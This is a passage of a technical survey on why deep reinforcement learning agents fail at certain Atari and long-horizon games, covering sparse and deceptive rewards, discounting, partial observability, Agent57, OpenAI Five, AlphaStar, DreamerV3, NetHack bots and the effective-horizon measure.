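In Gravitar, a better learner with more data seems to have been enough, even though rewards were no more frequent. DQN scored 307, while PPO reached 3,426 without an exploration bonus, slightly above the human average that Burda and colleagues list. The same explanation seems wrong for Pitfall!, where ordinary agents never found a positive reward that they could have learned from. Montezuma's Revenge is in between, since a good learner could get about 2,500 points without special exploration but needed help to go much further.

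A tie between ε-greedy and exploration bonuses also doesn't prove that exploration was easy. Both scored well below humans on most of these games, and both may have explored badly. Go-Explore later beat the average human on all of them. Sparse reward was therefore an obstacle, but how much it mattered depended on the game and the learner, and a label such as "sparse" doesn't describe either.

### Rewards that point the wrong way

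An agent can also fail when rewards are easy to find. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* calls Pitfall! *deceptive* as well as sparse. An agent loses a few points when it hits an enemy, and the treasures are far away, so most algorithms learn to stand still. These penalties are worse than no reward, because an agent that has learned not to move is less likely to find a treasure than one that moves at random.

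Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested this kind of failure directly in four small games designed to mislead a player. They trained A2C, a close relative of A3C, five times on each level. The traps were chosen before the scores were known, whereas most explanations of the Atari results came afterward. The games had no matching versions without the traps, so the experiment shows that such traps can defeat a learner but not how much of the difficulty each one caused.

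In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a short path with a few coins and a longer one with more, and can't switch afterwards. A2C learned to take the longer path on the smallest level and usually took it on the next size up, but it took the shorter path on the largest. Because distance also matters here, the game combines a misleading reward with an exploration problem, much as Emekligil's simplified Pac-Man did.

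Flower is a clearer case. Flowers grow from worthless seeds until they are worth ten points each, so the best plan is to wait for them to grow. Early in training, A2C was slow to reach the flowers, which gave them time to grow. As it got faster, it began to pick them too soon, and its score fell. The agent had already experienced the larger rewards, so a lack of exploration did not cause the failure.

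WaferThinMints gives a point for each of the first nine mints the player eats, but the tenth kills the player and costs 20 points. A2C averaged −6.21, the lowest score of the seven programs tested. The other six could use a simulator to look ahead, which helps a lot when the next mint is fatal. A2C was also still improving when training stopped, so more training might have helped.

In Invest, the player hands points to one of three bankers and gets back a larger sum later. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock, and the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, which is twice the profit per tick. At first, A2C ran into all three by accident and scored fairly well. Then it learned to avoid them because investing immediately lost points. It eventually went back to the green banker, who returned points soonest, but never to the other two.

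After each investment, the A2C agent also ran to a far corner and waited there for the money, although standing next to the banker would have let it reinvest sooner. The agent had found the reward many times, but because the walk took about as long as the repayment, it had apparently learned to credit part of the reward to touching the corner. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food at regular intervals whatever they did and developed rituals as if these brought the food. A2C still averaged 69.6 points, more than five of the six planning programs, but the best planning program scored 190.

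## Why did delayed danger and long episodes make learning harder?

In Invest, the A2C agent misjudged which of its actions had earned a reward that came 30 ticks later. In some Atari games the delay is hundreds of steps, and discounting shrinks the reward or penalty that the agent must link to an earlier action.

With a discount factor of γ, a loss k steps away is weighted by γ^k. At DQN's γ of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%. An agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, so 1,000 steps take about a minute. The *discount horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes reward into account.

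| γ | Discount horizon | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 500 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% | 49 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 74% | 22% | 5% | 166 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 499 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 4,999 |

Discounting can make a harmful action look good. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a path that earns 50 points and then loses 50. The path adds nothing to the final score, but its discounted value is positive because the loss comes second. If the loss came 100 steps after the gain, an agent with γ = 0.99 would value the path at 50 − 18 = 32 points.

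Raising γ gives later rewards more weight, but it also makes value estimates noisier. Suppose the reward at each step varies randomly and independently, with the same variance. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) shows that the later rewards then add variance equal to γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, or γ²/(1−γ²), times that of a single reward. The last column of the table gives this multiple. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it about tenfold, so the learner needs about ten times as much experience for an equally precise estimate. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) found that TD3, a standard algorithm, did best at a γ of about 0.99 and failed at higher values, even though the task required looking further ahead.

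### Skiing

The score in Skiing depends on the skier's time, and the game adds five seconds at the finish for each missed gate. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), a near-perfect run takes about 500 steps, a random one about 1,300 and a very slow one about 4,500. Even in a fast run, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 reduces the weight of the penalty for missing the first gate by over 99%.

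The same paper points out that an agent with a small γ prefers slow runs because they postpone the penalty, but that the slower the run, the larger the γ it needs to learn anything about the gates. The rough calculation below shows how severe this problem can get. It uses deductions of about 100 points per second (6.7 per step) and 500 points per missed gate, which fit the published scores. The careless run misses 17 gates, about as many as the score for random play implies.

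| Run | Final score | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and clean, 500 steps | −3,300 | −662 | −3,200 |
| Fast and careless, 500 steps | −11,800 | −718 | −10,900 |
| Very slow and clean, 4,500 steps | −30,000 | −667 | −19,800 |

At γ = 0.99, the very slow run looks better than the careless one and almost as good as the perfect one. Some agents scored about as badly as the very slow run. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game, scored −29,968, much worse than random play's −17,098.

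DQN also cuts every reward to between −1 and +1 so that it can use the same settings on every game. A penalty of thousands of points at the finish therefore counts as only −1. The 2021 paper notes that an agent can't learn Skiing this way, so DQN failed at that game partly because of a design choice that none of the four features describes.

The paper's own agent, C-DQN, kept the full rewards and used a γ of about 0.9998. It also changed DQN's training rule to stop the error from growing each time the second copy of the network is updated. C-DQN scored −3,697, better than the human reference of −4,337. Ordinary DQN with the same settings scored −29,751, so a long horizon did not help without stable training. The researchers had chosen γ to suit this game, so the result doesn't reliably predict how C-DQN would do on a new one.

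*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) shortened the delay without changing the horizon. A model learns to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states, and the agent receives each state's contribution as a reward as soon as it visits that state. In Skiing, the agent learned from these rewards instead of the game's own and solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps. *RUDDER* (2018) used a related method in Bowling, where points arrive only at the end of a turn. That delay may be why DQN reached just 15% of human performance in Bowling, which the 2016 taxonomy lists as easy to explore.

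Writing an immediate reward by hand is hard. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a reward based on the skier's position relative to the next two flags. The skier learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

### How Agent57 passed the human mark on every game

Skiing needs a long horizon, but a long horizon makes learning noisy and unstable in other games. Badia and colleagues therefore let the agent choose its horizon for each game. They built on *Never Give Up* (2020), which trains several policies, some to explore and some to score.

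Agent57 has 32 such policies. Each maximises the game's reward plus β times an exploration bonus, with its own values of β and γ. At one extreme, β is 0 and γ is 0.9999, which suits an agent trying to score in a game with late rewards. At the other, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.99, because the bonus arrives so often that the agent doesn't need to look far ahead. One network estimates the value of the game's rewards and another estimates the value of the bonus, because a single network struggled when the rewards and the bonus differed greatly in size.

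A *bandit*, an algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, picks the policy for each game. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the best recent average score, with some allowance for policies it has seldom tried. It compares policies by their undiscounted scores, so postponing a penalty doesn't improve a policy's score. In Skiing, the bandit soon settled on a large discount factor γ. In Gravitar, it began with exploratory policies and short horizons, then moved to longer horizons.

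Badia's team also tested incomplete versions of the agent. One had the exploration bonus but no bandit. Another was R2D2 with a bandit added to choose γ, but without the bonus. R2D2 is a descendant of DQN whose network carries a memory from step to step.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Solaris | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | −229 | 1,236 | −17,098 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 12,327 | −4,337 |
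| Bonus, no bandit | 11,540 | 15,195 | 44,771 | −19,818 |
| Bandit for γ, no bonus | 3,000 | 0 | 67,306 | −3,851 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | 44,200 | −4,203 |
| MEME (2022) | 12,437 | 46,735 | 28,176 | −3,273 |

With only the bonus, the agent beat the human in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! but did worse than random play in Skiing, whereas with only the bandit it beat the human in Skiing and failed in the other two games. These results show that sparse reward and delay are separate problems with separate remedies, which makes them much better evidence than the labels on DQN's failures.

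Solaris, a space game of travel, combat and refuelling across a large map, is a less clear case. Badia and colleagues group it with Skiing as a test of long-term credit assignment, but both incomplete agents scored above the human benchmark in Solaris. Training the network on longer stretches of play helped most. A network with a memory learns from recorded stretches, and an error late in a stretch can correct only what the network did earlier in that stretch. Doubling the stretch from 80 to 160 steps raised Agent57's score in Solaris from 17,254 to 44,200, but in Skiing only from −4,279 to −4,203.

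R2D2 showed the same split. It scored higher in Solaris with the longer stretch (52,501, against 14,815 with γ fixed at 0.9999) but higher in Skiing with the fixed γ (−4,596, against −10,784). Scores varied widely between runs, but the two games seem to have had different obstacles. The longer stretch may also have trained the network to retain useful information, so the Solaris result could reflect memory as much as delay.

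### What it cost, and how the cost fell

Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. Skiing was the last game it beat and took 78 billion frames, which is about 41 years of continuous play and 390 times DQN's training. Badia and colleagues attribute the long training on Skiing to the noise that comes with a large discount factor (γ). The human benchmark in Skiing was also unusually hard to beat, because the best possible score, −3,272, is only 108% on the human-normalised scale. Agent57 reached 101%. An agent therefore has to play Skiing almost perfectly to beat the benchmark, whereas it can reach 200% in Montezuma's Revenge while playing far from perfectly.

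*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that reduced the total to 390 million frames. DQN and Agent57 compute their targets with an older copy of the network, which slows the spread of information about a reward to earlier states. MEME uses the current network instead, and ignores updates that would take its estimates too far from the older copy's. Removing this change hurt performance more than removing any other the team tested. MEME also trains each of its policies on the experience collected by all of them, and reuses old experience more often.

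The largest reduction in experience was in Skiing, where MEME needed roughly 110 million frames, 721 times fewer than Agent57. After 200 million frames, the original limit for DQN, MEME was above the human mark on 54 of the 57 games. The other three were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, all from the group with sparse rewards. The delay in Skiing had slowed earlier agents so much largely because of how they learned. But Kapturowski's team tuned MEME on eight games that included all four in the table, so part of the improvement may be specific to those games.

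### When the delayed event is harm

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) point out in *Graying the black box* that the submarine in Seaquest has to surface for air, but the player loses a life if it surfaces without a rescued diver. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is aboard.

Two papers studied agents that never learned to surface, mapping which parts of the screen affected the agents' choices. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) found no strong response to the oxygen bar and suggested that the agent had not connected an empty bar with the end of the game. The agent in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) did respond to the bar, but it had learned to stay within a narrow band of water and shoot to either side, so it never found out how to get more air. These maps are open to interpretation, but the second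 agent's trouble looks more like poor exploration than an inability to see the danger.

Later agents had no difficulty with Seaquest. Agent57 and MuZero both scored just under a million, against 42,055 for the human, although MuZero failed completely in Skiing. One likely reason for the difference is that a Seaquest player who is low on air can usually still surface, so the decision that matters comes shortly before the death it prevents, however long the submarine has been down. A skier can't go back up to a missed gate, so the decision that matters may come 500 steps before the penalty.

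Space Fortress, a game that psychologists designed in the 1980s to study how people acquire skills, has a different kind of danger. The player flies a ship around a fortress and has to hit it ten times, with more than a quarter of a second between shots. Firing faster resets the count to zero. After the tenth hit the rule reverses, and only two shots within a quarter of a second destroy the fortress. Agarwal, Hope and Sycara (2018), in *Challenges of Context and Time in Reinforcement Learning*, trained three algorithms on it for 45 million steps each, with three versions of the reward:

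- With the game's own rewards for destroying the fortress and penalties for losing the ship or firing, no algorithm ever destroyed the fortress. PPO and A2C learned to stop firing, since each missile cost points.
- With an extra point for every hit and a point off for every reset, PPO destroyed about one fortress per game.
- With a point for each hit only up to the tenth, and a bonus for destroying the fortress, PPO destroyed more than 40 per game. People who knew the rules averaged 28 in an easier version, where the ship aims itself, and 11 in the full game.

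Delay can't be the main explanation. Ten hits take at least 2.5 seconds, or 75 steps, so with the team's γ of 0.99, the reward for destroying the fortress still has about 47% of its weight at the first hit. The second version also penalised a reset immediately, and PPO still failed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the agents could not recognise when to change strategy, but their experiment allows another explanation. In the second version, an agent that kept firing slowly after the tenth hit still earned a point per hit, so it had little reason to destroy the fortress. The third version removed that incentive and also marked the moment to switch.

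### Delay, irreversibility and length

Episode length matters when it lets a delay grow, as it does when a skier moves slowly, but length alone does not explain these failures. A good run in Skiing lasts only 500 steps, about 33 seconds, far less than a game of Atlantis, which is easy.

There is less evidence on irreversibility, because none of these experiments varied it while holding the delay fixed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that tasks with known dead ends could serve as a test. A fatal mistake during training is also less serious than it would be in life, because the game restarts and the agent can try again. The agent still loses the chance to see what comes later in that game, which is mainly a problem for exploration.

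The evidence is strongest for delay. Agents could learn Skiing with either a longer horizon or earlier rewards, although a missed gate remained just as permanent and the course was no shorter. The relevant delay seems to be the time between the player's last chance to avoid harm and the harm's effect on the score. Irreversibility can lengthen that delay by making the last chance come earlier, which would explain why Skiing went unsolved for so much longer than Seaquest. But this conclusion rests largely on Skiing, since agents improved on Solaris through a different remedy and on Space Fortress through a change in what earned reward.

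## Did partial observability predict failure, and did later games fit the pattern?

Training on longer stretches of play raised scores in Solaris, perhaps because it taught the agents to remember things that had left the screen. An agent needs that kind of memory in a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, where it sees only an observation o instead of the full state s it would see in an ordinary decision process. The state determines the probability of each observation, so two states that call for different actions can look identical.

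A still picture of Pong doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. Suppose the two are equally common, and moving the paddle up is worth +1 if the ball is rising and −1 if it is falling. If a network is given only the picture, its best estimate of that value is 0, which is wrong in both cases, and more training doesn't help.

### Why four frames were usually enough

The complete state of an Atari game fits in the console's 128 bytes of memory, and the four frames DQN receives as input usually show enough of that state to choose an action. Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone report in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that, with four frames as input, they found no partially observable games among the 49 on which DQN was originally tested.

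That is probably too generous, since the stack omits rooms that the player has left in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. But games with many rooms also tend to have sparse rewards, and DQN failed on games that show everything on one screen too, such as Asteroids. Partial observability probably explains few of DQN's 20 failures.

Hausknecht and Stone had to create partial observability to study it, so they made a version of Pong in which the whole screen goes blank with probability 0.5 at each step. An agent needs at least two visible frames to work out the ball's direction. A stack of four frames has fewer than two visible ones 31% of the time, compared with about 1% for a stack of ten.

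Researchers compared DQN with a *recurrent* network, which can carry information forward by feeding part of its output back into itself at the next step. The recurrent network saw one frame at a time and trained on sequences of ten. In flickering Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, it scored 12.1 and standard DQN scored −9.9.

Pong turned out to be exceptional. These are the results for five of the other nine games, with agents that trained on the same kind of screen they were tested on:

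| Game | DQN, normal | DQN, flickering | Recurrent, normal | Recurrent, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,923 | 1,686 | 3,269 | 618 |
| Frostbite | 519 | 436 | 2,875 | 414 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,363 | 1,824 | 2,048 | 1,739 |
| Bowling | 72 | 57 | 62 | 66 |
| Asteroids | 1,070 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,032 |

The recurrent network had no consistent advantage across the ten flickering games. Blank frames lowered scores sharply in Beam Rider and hardly at all in Asteroids, although the agent already played Asteroids badly, so its score had little room to fall. Knowing that half the frames were missing was not enough to predict how far a score would drop. Flickering is also a mild form of partial observability, since whatever disappears usually returns within a frame or two.

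### Four long games with hidden information

Later researchers worked on games in which information stays hidden for minutes at a time. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map and see only the parts near their own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five. StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and commands an army, hides the map in much the same way. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes DeepMind's program, AlphaStar.

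In Minecraft, the player digs and crafts in a randomly generated world. Researchers often set agents the goal of obtaining a diamond, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues did in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. Each game has a new dungeon, and the player has only one life. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues report on a NetHack competition in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022).

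All four games have every feature on the Atari list. Reaching the real goal takes a long chain of actions, early mistakes can cause harm much later, and much of the world is out of sight.

| Game | Hidden from the agent | Decisions per game | Help during training | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | Map away from its own team | About 20,000 | Rewards for 20 kinds of event besides winning | Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for 180 days | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
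| StarCraft II | Opponent's units out of sight | Thousands | 971,000 human games | 384 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Minecraft diamond | Everything out of view, including ore underground | Up to 36,000 | A reward for each new item on the way | 1 GPU for 9 days | Every trained agent found a diamond |
| NetHack | Unexplored areas and other levels | Hundreds of thousands to win | Extra rewards for some characters | 16 GPUs, 10 billion steps | At best about a third of a hand-coded bot's score |

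The training figures for NetHack come from Kakao Brain, a leading team in the competition's neural-network track.

### Dota 2 and shaped rewards

OpenAI gave its agent *shaped* rewards, meaning extra rewards for progress towards the goal. The agent earned 5 points for a win, 2.25 for an outer tower and a little for every piece of gold, and lost 1 point for a death. In a smaller experiment, the team rewarded only winning and losing. The agent learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, random play rates 0, a hand-written bot that beats beginners rates about 105, and the version that beat the champions rates 254.

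So the agent learned even though it was rewarded only once in a game of thousands of decisions, probably because it played against copies of itself. One side has to win, so even a terrible player wins about half its games, whereas a terrible player of Montezuma's Revenge almost never gets the key.

Delay was also less of an obstacle than on Atari. When Berner and colleagues took a trained agent and lengthened its discount horizon from 3 minutes to between 6 and 12, it won more often. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions, more than ten times the length of a good run in Skiing. Long horizons make value estimates noisy, but OpenAI Five averaged each update over as many as 3 million decisions, while DQN used 32. The network updates alone took 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 7 × 10^22 operations. The machines that performed them accounted for only about 30% of the cost of training,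 and most of the rest was spent on playing practice games. A fresh run with the final settings needed only a fifth as much computation for its updates and beat the original agent in 98% of games. Much of the original cost therefore came from working out the design.

The game was somewhat easier than the one people play. The agent supported 17 of the 117 characters, relied on hand-written rules to buy equipment, and received lists of numbers instead of pixels. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the human players abandoned, but 29 teams beat it.

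### StarCraft II and human games

AlphaStar began by imitating human players, which alone placed it above 84% of them. It then improved by playing against a league of other versions of itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Vinyals and colleagues tested the importance of the human data in a smaller setting, with one map and one type of army. The full method reached a rating of 1,540, while an agent trained without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" opponent.

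Self-play also produced many wins in StarCraft II, so a lack of reward can't fully explain the difficulty. Vinyals and colleagues argue that an agent would almost never find a complete new strategy by chance, such as building aircraft and using them well, because that takes a precise sequence over thousands of steps. An agent that carries out only part of the strategy loses more often than one that sticks to ground forces. Pitfall! presents a similar obstacle, since the first steps towards the treasure also lower the score.

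Training on recorded games alone can produce a stronger agent than imitation does. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports an agent that learned only from recordings of human games and beat an earlier imitation agent 90% of the time.

AlphaStar also provides the clearest evidence that partial observability made learning harder. During training, the network that estimated who was winning received both players' information, while the network that chose actions received only its own side's. Removing the opponent's information from the first network cut the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 82% to 22%. Hidden information was therefore a serious obstacle during training, but the finished agent played well without access to it, relying on a recurrent memory. This training method works only if the trainer can see what the agent can't, as in a simulator.

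### Minecraft and rewards along the way

To get a diamond in Minecraft, an agent has to obtain a sequence of 12 items, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Researchers identified the features that make this difficult in advance. Hafner and colleagues cite a 2019 competition proposal that listed sparse rewards, hard exploration, long time horizons and varied worlds. The task remained difficult for several years, during which successful agents needed human recordings and other agents needed a specially designed sequence of easier tasks to make progress.

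Hafner's team then succeeded without either. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps. Every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play. DreamerV3's discount horizon was 333 steps, less than 1% of a full-length game. This was probably enough because the agent earned a reward for each new item, which split one long task into shorter ones.

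The team also made blocks easier to break. Normally a player has to hold a key down to break a block, and an agent with a 10% chance of letting go at each step would hold it for 50 steps in only about one attempt in 200. Finding a diamond at some point in training is also a much less demanding standard than beating professionals.

Even so, the computing power required fell quickly. VPT, a 2022 agent that used a keyboard and mouse as people do, needed human recordings and 720 GPUs for nine days. DreamerV3 used one GPU for the same length of time. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), its successor, Dreamer 4, was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the recordings at 2,500 hours of human play. Dreamer 4's world model still has a short memory and makes mistakes about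 what the player is carrying, so the agent succeeded even though partial observability remained unsolved.

### NetHack and the hand-coded bots

To win NetHack, a player descends through about 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and climbs back out. The 2021 competition accepted both trained agents and hand-written programs, and hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300. That was nearly three times the median of the best entry in the neural-network track, which used hand-written rules for everything except fighting. No entry came close to winning the game. People who win score about 7 million points on average, and the organisers describe 5,300 as only just above a beginner's score.

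Hambro and colleagues suggest several reasons. The hand-written bots contained explicit strategies and knowledge of the game, which an agent would struggle to discover from sparse rewards with 113 actions to choose from. Learning how events far apart in the game are connected was also an unsolved problem. Starvation was a common cause of death, partly because some agents stayed on the safer upper levels until they ran out of food. AutoAscend handled this delayed danger with rules to eat safe corpses until full, then rations, and to pray if about to faint.

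These explanations came after the results, but Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus partly tested them in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). They trained networks to copy the AutoAscend bot from about 110,000 recorded games with a median length of roughly 27,500 steps. Copying requires neither rewards nor exploration, so if those were the only obstacles, the networks should have come close to the bot's score. The best median score from copying alone was 914. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 972, compared with 4,918 for AutoAscend.

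More recordings did not close the gap, as the average score levelled off at about 1,000 when the number of games approached 100,000. A network twice the size did worse. Scores fell sharply when the researchers removed the part of the network that summarised the whole game and left it with only the last 64 steps, so memory clearly mattered. Training the simplest network with labels for the strategy AutoAscend was following raised its median score by half. AutoAscend's choices depend on plans and on notes about other levels, which don't appear on the screen, so a network that copies it has to infer them.

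But Piterbarg and colleagues trained each network for only 48 hours on one GPU, far less compute than OpenAI Five or AlphaStar used. Their results show that copying did not remove the difficulty at that smaller scale.

### What the feature list leaves out

The four games share the same features, but agents' results range from beating world champions to scoring roughly as well as a beginner. A 2018 prediction that agents would fail at long games with hidden information would have been wrong about Dota 2 and StarCraft II within about a year.

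The features were more useful for predicting where a simple method would need help. Without human games, AlphaStar's method lost to the weakest built-in opponent, and without shaped rewards OpenAI Five learned far more slowly. A forecast therefore has to specify the method, the budget and the help the agent will get, because whether agents fail at a game like NetHack depends on how much researchers decide to spend. A testable forecast would be that a particular algorithm will fail at NetHack with 16 GPUs and no demonstrations.

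Helping the agent also changes the features used to predict failure. Shaped rewards turn a sparse-reward game into a dense-reward one and shorten the delay between an action and its reward. Demonstrations replace much of the random search, and more computation averages out the noise from long horizons. Minecraft with 12 rewards on the way to the diamond is a different learning problem from Minecraft with a reward only for the diamond. Labels such as "sparse reward" therefore describe the whole training setup, not just the game, and researchers choose much of that setup after they have seen which games are hard.

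### When the test differs from the training

An agent can also fail because the game changes after training, which is not on the list. Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on normal screens and tested them on flickering ones. Scores fell substantially for both kinds of network, though less for the recurrent one.

Most Atari experiments can't reveal this weakness because they train and test on the same game. OpenAI built Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, to expose it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an agent has to cope with new layouts, objects and timings instead of memorising a few fixed levels. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual test, in which agents train on 200 levels of a game and then play levels from the full range. The new levels have the same kinds of reward, delay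 and hidden information as the old ones, so none of the four features can explain why an agent does well on the 200 and badly on the rest.

Harder levels could still explain a drop in a test like this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) addressed that possibility by making Atari games easier, overwriting the console's memory during play. In some of the modified versions, the cars in Freeway stand still, the ice blocks in Frostbite don't move, and nothing can kill the player in Kangaroo.

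Six kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent played 15 altered games, and scores fell severely in most of them. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the others, held up best but still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. About 130 people each played one game and its altered version, and they did better on the altered version in 13 games. The two exceptions were Bank Heist, where the change added police cars as well as larger rewards, and Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

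Pong shows how an agent can play well and still be this fragile. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height by watching the paddle. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. A player who watches the ball should be unaffected, but the agent loses the cue it had learned to use.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because they had 15 minutes on the altered game and could adapt as they played, while the agents' networks no longer changed. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts instead of the intended skills, but some of the human advantage may come from continued learning. The fall in the agents' own scores doesn't depend on that comparison. Several of the alterations removed dangers or simplified the timing, so a forecaster who relied on the four features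 would have expected those scores to rise.

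## Can one measured quantity predict failure better than a list of features?

Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge are both labeled "sparse reward" games, but DQN learned only Freeway. A number calculated for each game might separate them. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes one called the *effective horizon*. It measures how much lookahead a player needs to identify the best next action when each sequence of moves is scored by continuing with random play.

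### Mapping 155 short games

Calculating such a number exactly requires a complete table of every state a game can reach and what each action does there. Laidlaw and colleagues built these tables for 155 environments, a collection they named BRIDGE. Of these, 67 come from Atari, 55 are Procgen levels, and 33 come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent opens doors and picks up keys to reach a goal. Their program starts from the opening state, tries every action, records the reward and the next state, and adds any new state to a queue. It repeats this for each state in the queue until none are left, then merges states that look the same, give the same rewards and lead to the same next states.

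The number of states grows too fast to cover whole games, so the team cut each game off after 10 to 200 decisions and dropped any version with more than 100 million states. At two decisions a second, most Atari entries cover only the first 5 to 100 seconds of play, with a single life. The entry for Montezuma's Revenge lasts six seconds, long enough to get the key. The games are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result. The 67 Atari entries come from only 39 games, with eight versions each of Freeway and Breakout.

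The team then trained PPO and DQN on every entry for up to 5 million steps. They counted a run as a success only if it reached the best possible score, a much stricter standard than the usual comparison with a human. In the 100-step version of Freeway, for example, PPO made 12 of a possible 13 crossings, which counted as a failure. PPO succeeded on 95 entries and DQN on 117.

### What random play reveals

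An action's value under random play is the average final score when a player takes that action and then plays at random until the game ends. In 104 of the 155 environments, a player who always picks the action with the highest value plays perfectly. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments (77%) but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Terrible play can reveal the best move because a good move often helps even if the player is clumsy afterwards. In Freeway, a step up the screen leaves the chicken closer to the far side whatever it does next.

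Sometimes the player has to look further ahead before random play gives the right answer. Laidlaw and colleagues built this into a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy or GORP:

1. It lists every possible sequence of k actions from the current step.
2. It plays each sequence m times, finishing each game with random actions, and averages the scores.
3. It takes the sequence with the highest average and permanently fixes its first action.
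4. It moves to the next step and repeats the process until it has fixed an action for the whole game.

If there are A actions and the game lasts T steps, the algorithm searches T times, tries A^k sequences each time, and plays m games of T steps for each sequence. The total is

T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The exponent combines the two costs, looking ahead and repeating random games. For each k, let m_k be the smallest number of repeats that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding a perfect policy. The effective horizon is the cheapest combination:

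H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

With 10 actions, for example, looking one move ahead and playing 1,000 random games per move gives H = 1 + 3 = 4. The required experience is T² · A^H steps. It grows exponentially with H, as it did with the number of correct actions in the corridor, but much more slowly with the game's length, T.

### Three versions of a small game

Consider a game of three moves, each of which can be left, straight or right. Going left all three times is always the best plan, but the rewards come in three versions:

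- In the helpful version, each left move earns 1 point until the player makes any other move.
- In the sparse version, the player earns 1 point for going left three times and nothing otherwise.
- The misleading version is the same as the sparse one, except that going right on the first move earns 0.75 points.

The table shows what each first move is worth if the player looks one, two or three moves ahead, chooses the best moves within that range and plays the rest at random. In the sparse version, for example, left is worth 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 when the player looks one move ahead, because the player still has to go left twice by chance.

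| Version | Left, 1 move ahead | Left, 2 ahead | Left, 3 ahead | Right, at any depth | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.44 | 2.33 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparse | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Misleading | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |

In the helpful version, one random game shows that left is better, because left always earns at least a point and right never does. The effective horizon is therefore 1 + log₃ 1 = 1.

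In the sparse version, left has the higher value at every depth, but a single random game usually scores 0 either way. If GORP breaks ties at random, it needs four games per move to have an even chance of playing perfectly, which gives 1 + log₃ 4 = 2.26. Looking two moves ahead with one random game per sequence takes fewer games and gives 2.

In the misleading version, right seems better until the player looks all three moves ahead. Playing more random games at a shallower depth only makes the player more confident in the wrong move. The effective horizon is therefore 3, the full length of the game.

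In a 20-move game, the helpful version still has an effective horizon of 1 and needs about 1,200 steps of experience, while the misleading version has an effective horizon of 20 and needs 1.4 trillion steps.

Rare rewards raise m, and misleading rewards raise k. Neither PPO nor DQN found the key in the six-second version of Montezuma's Revenge. The right actions there already have the best average reward when followed by random play, so k can be 1, but the paper's upper bound on the effective horizon is 8.2. With 18 actions, that means about a billion random games per action.

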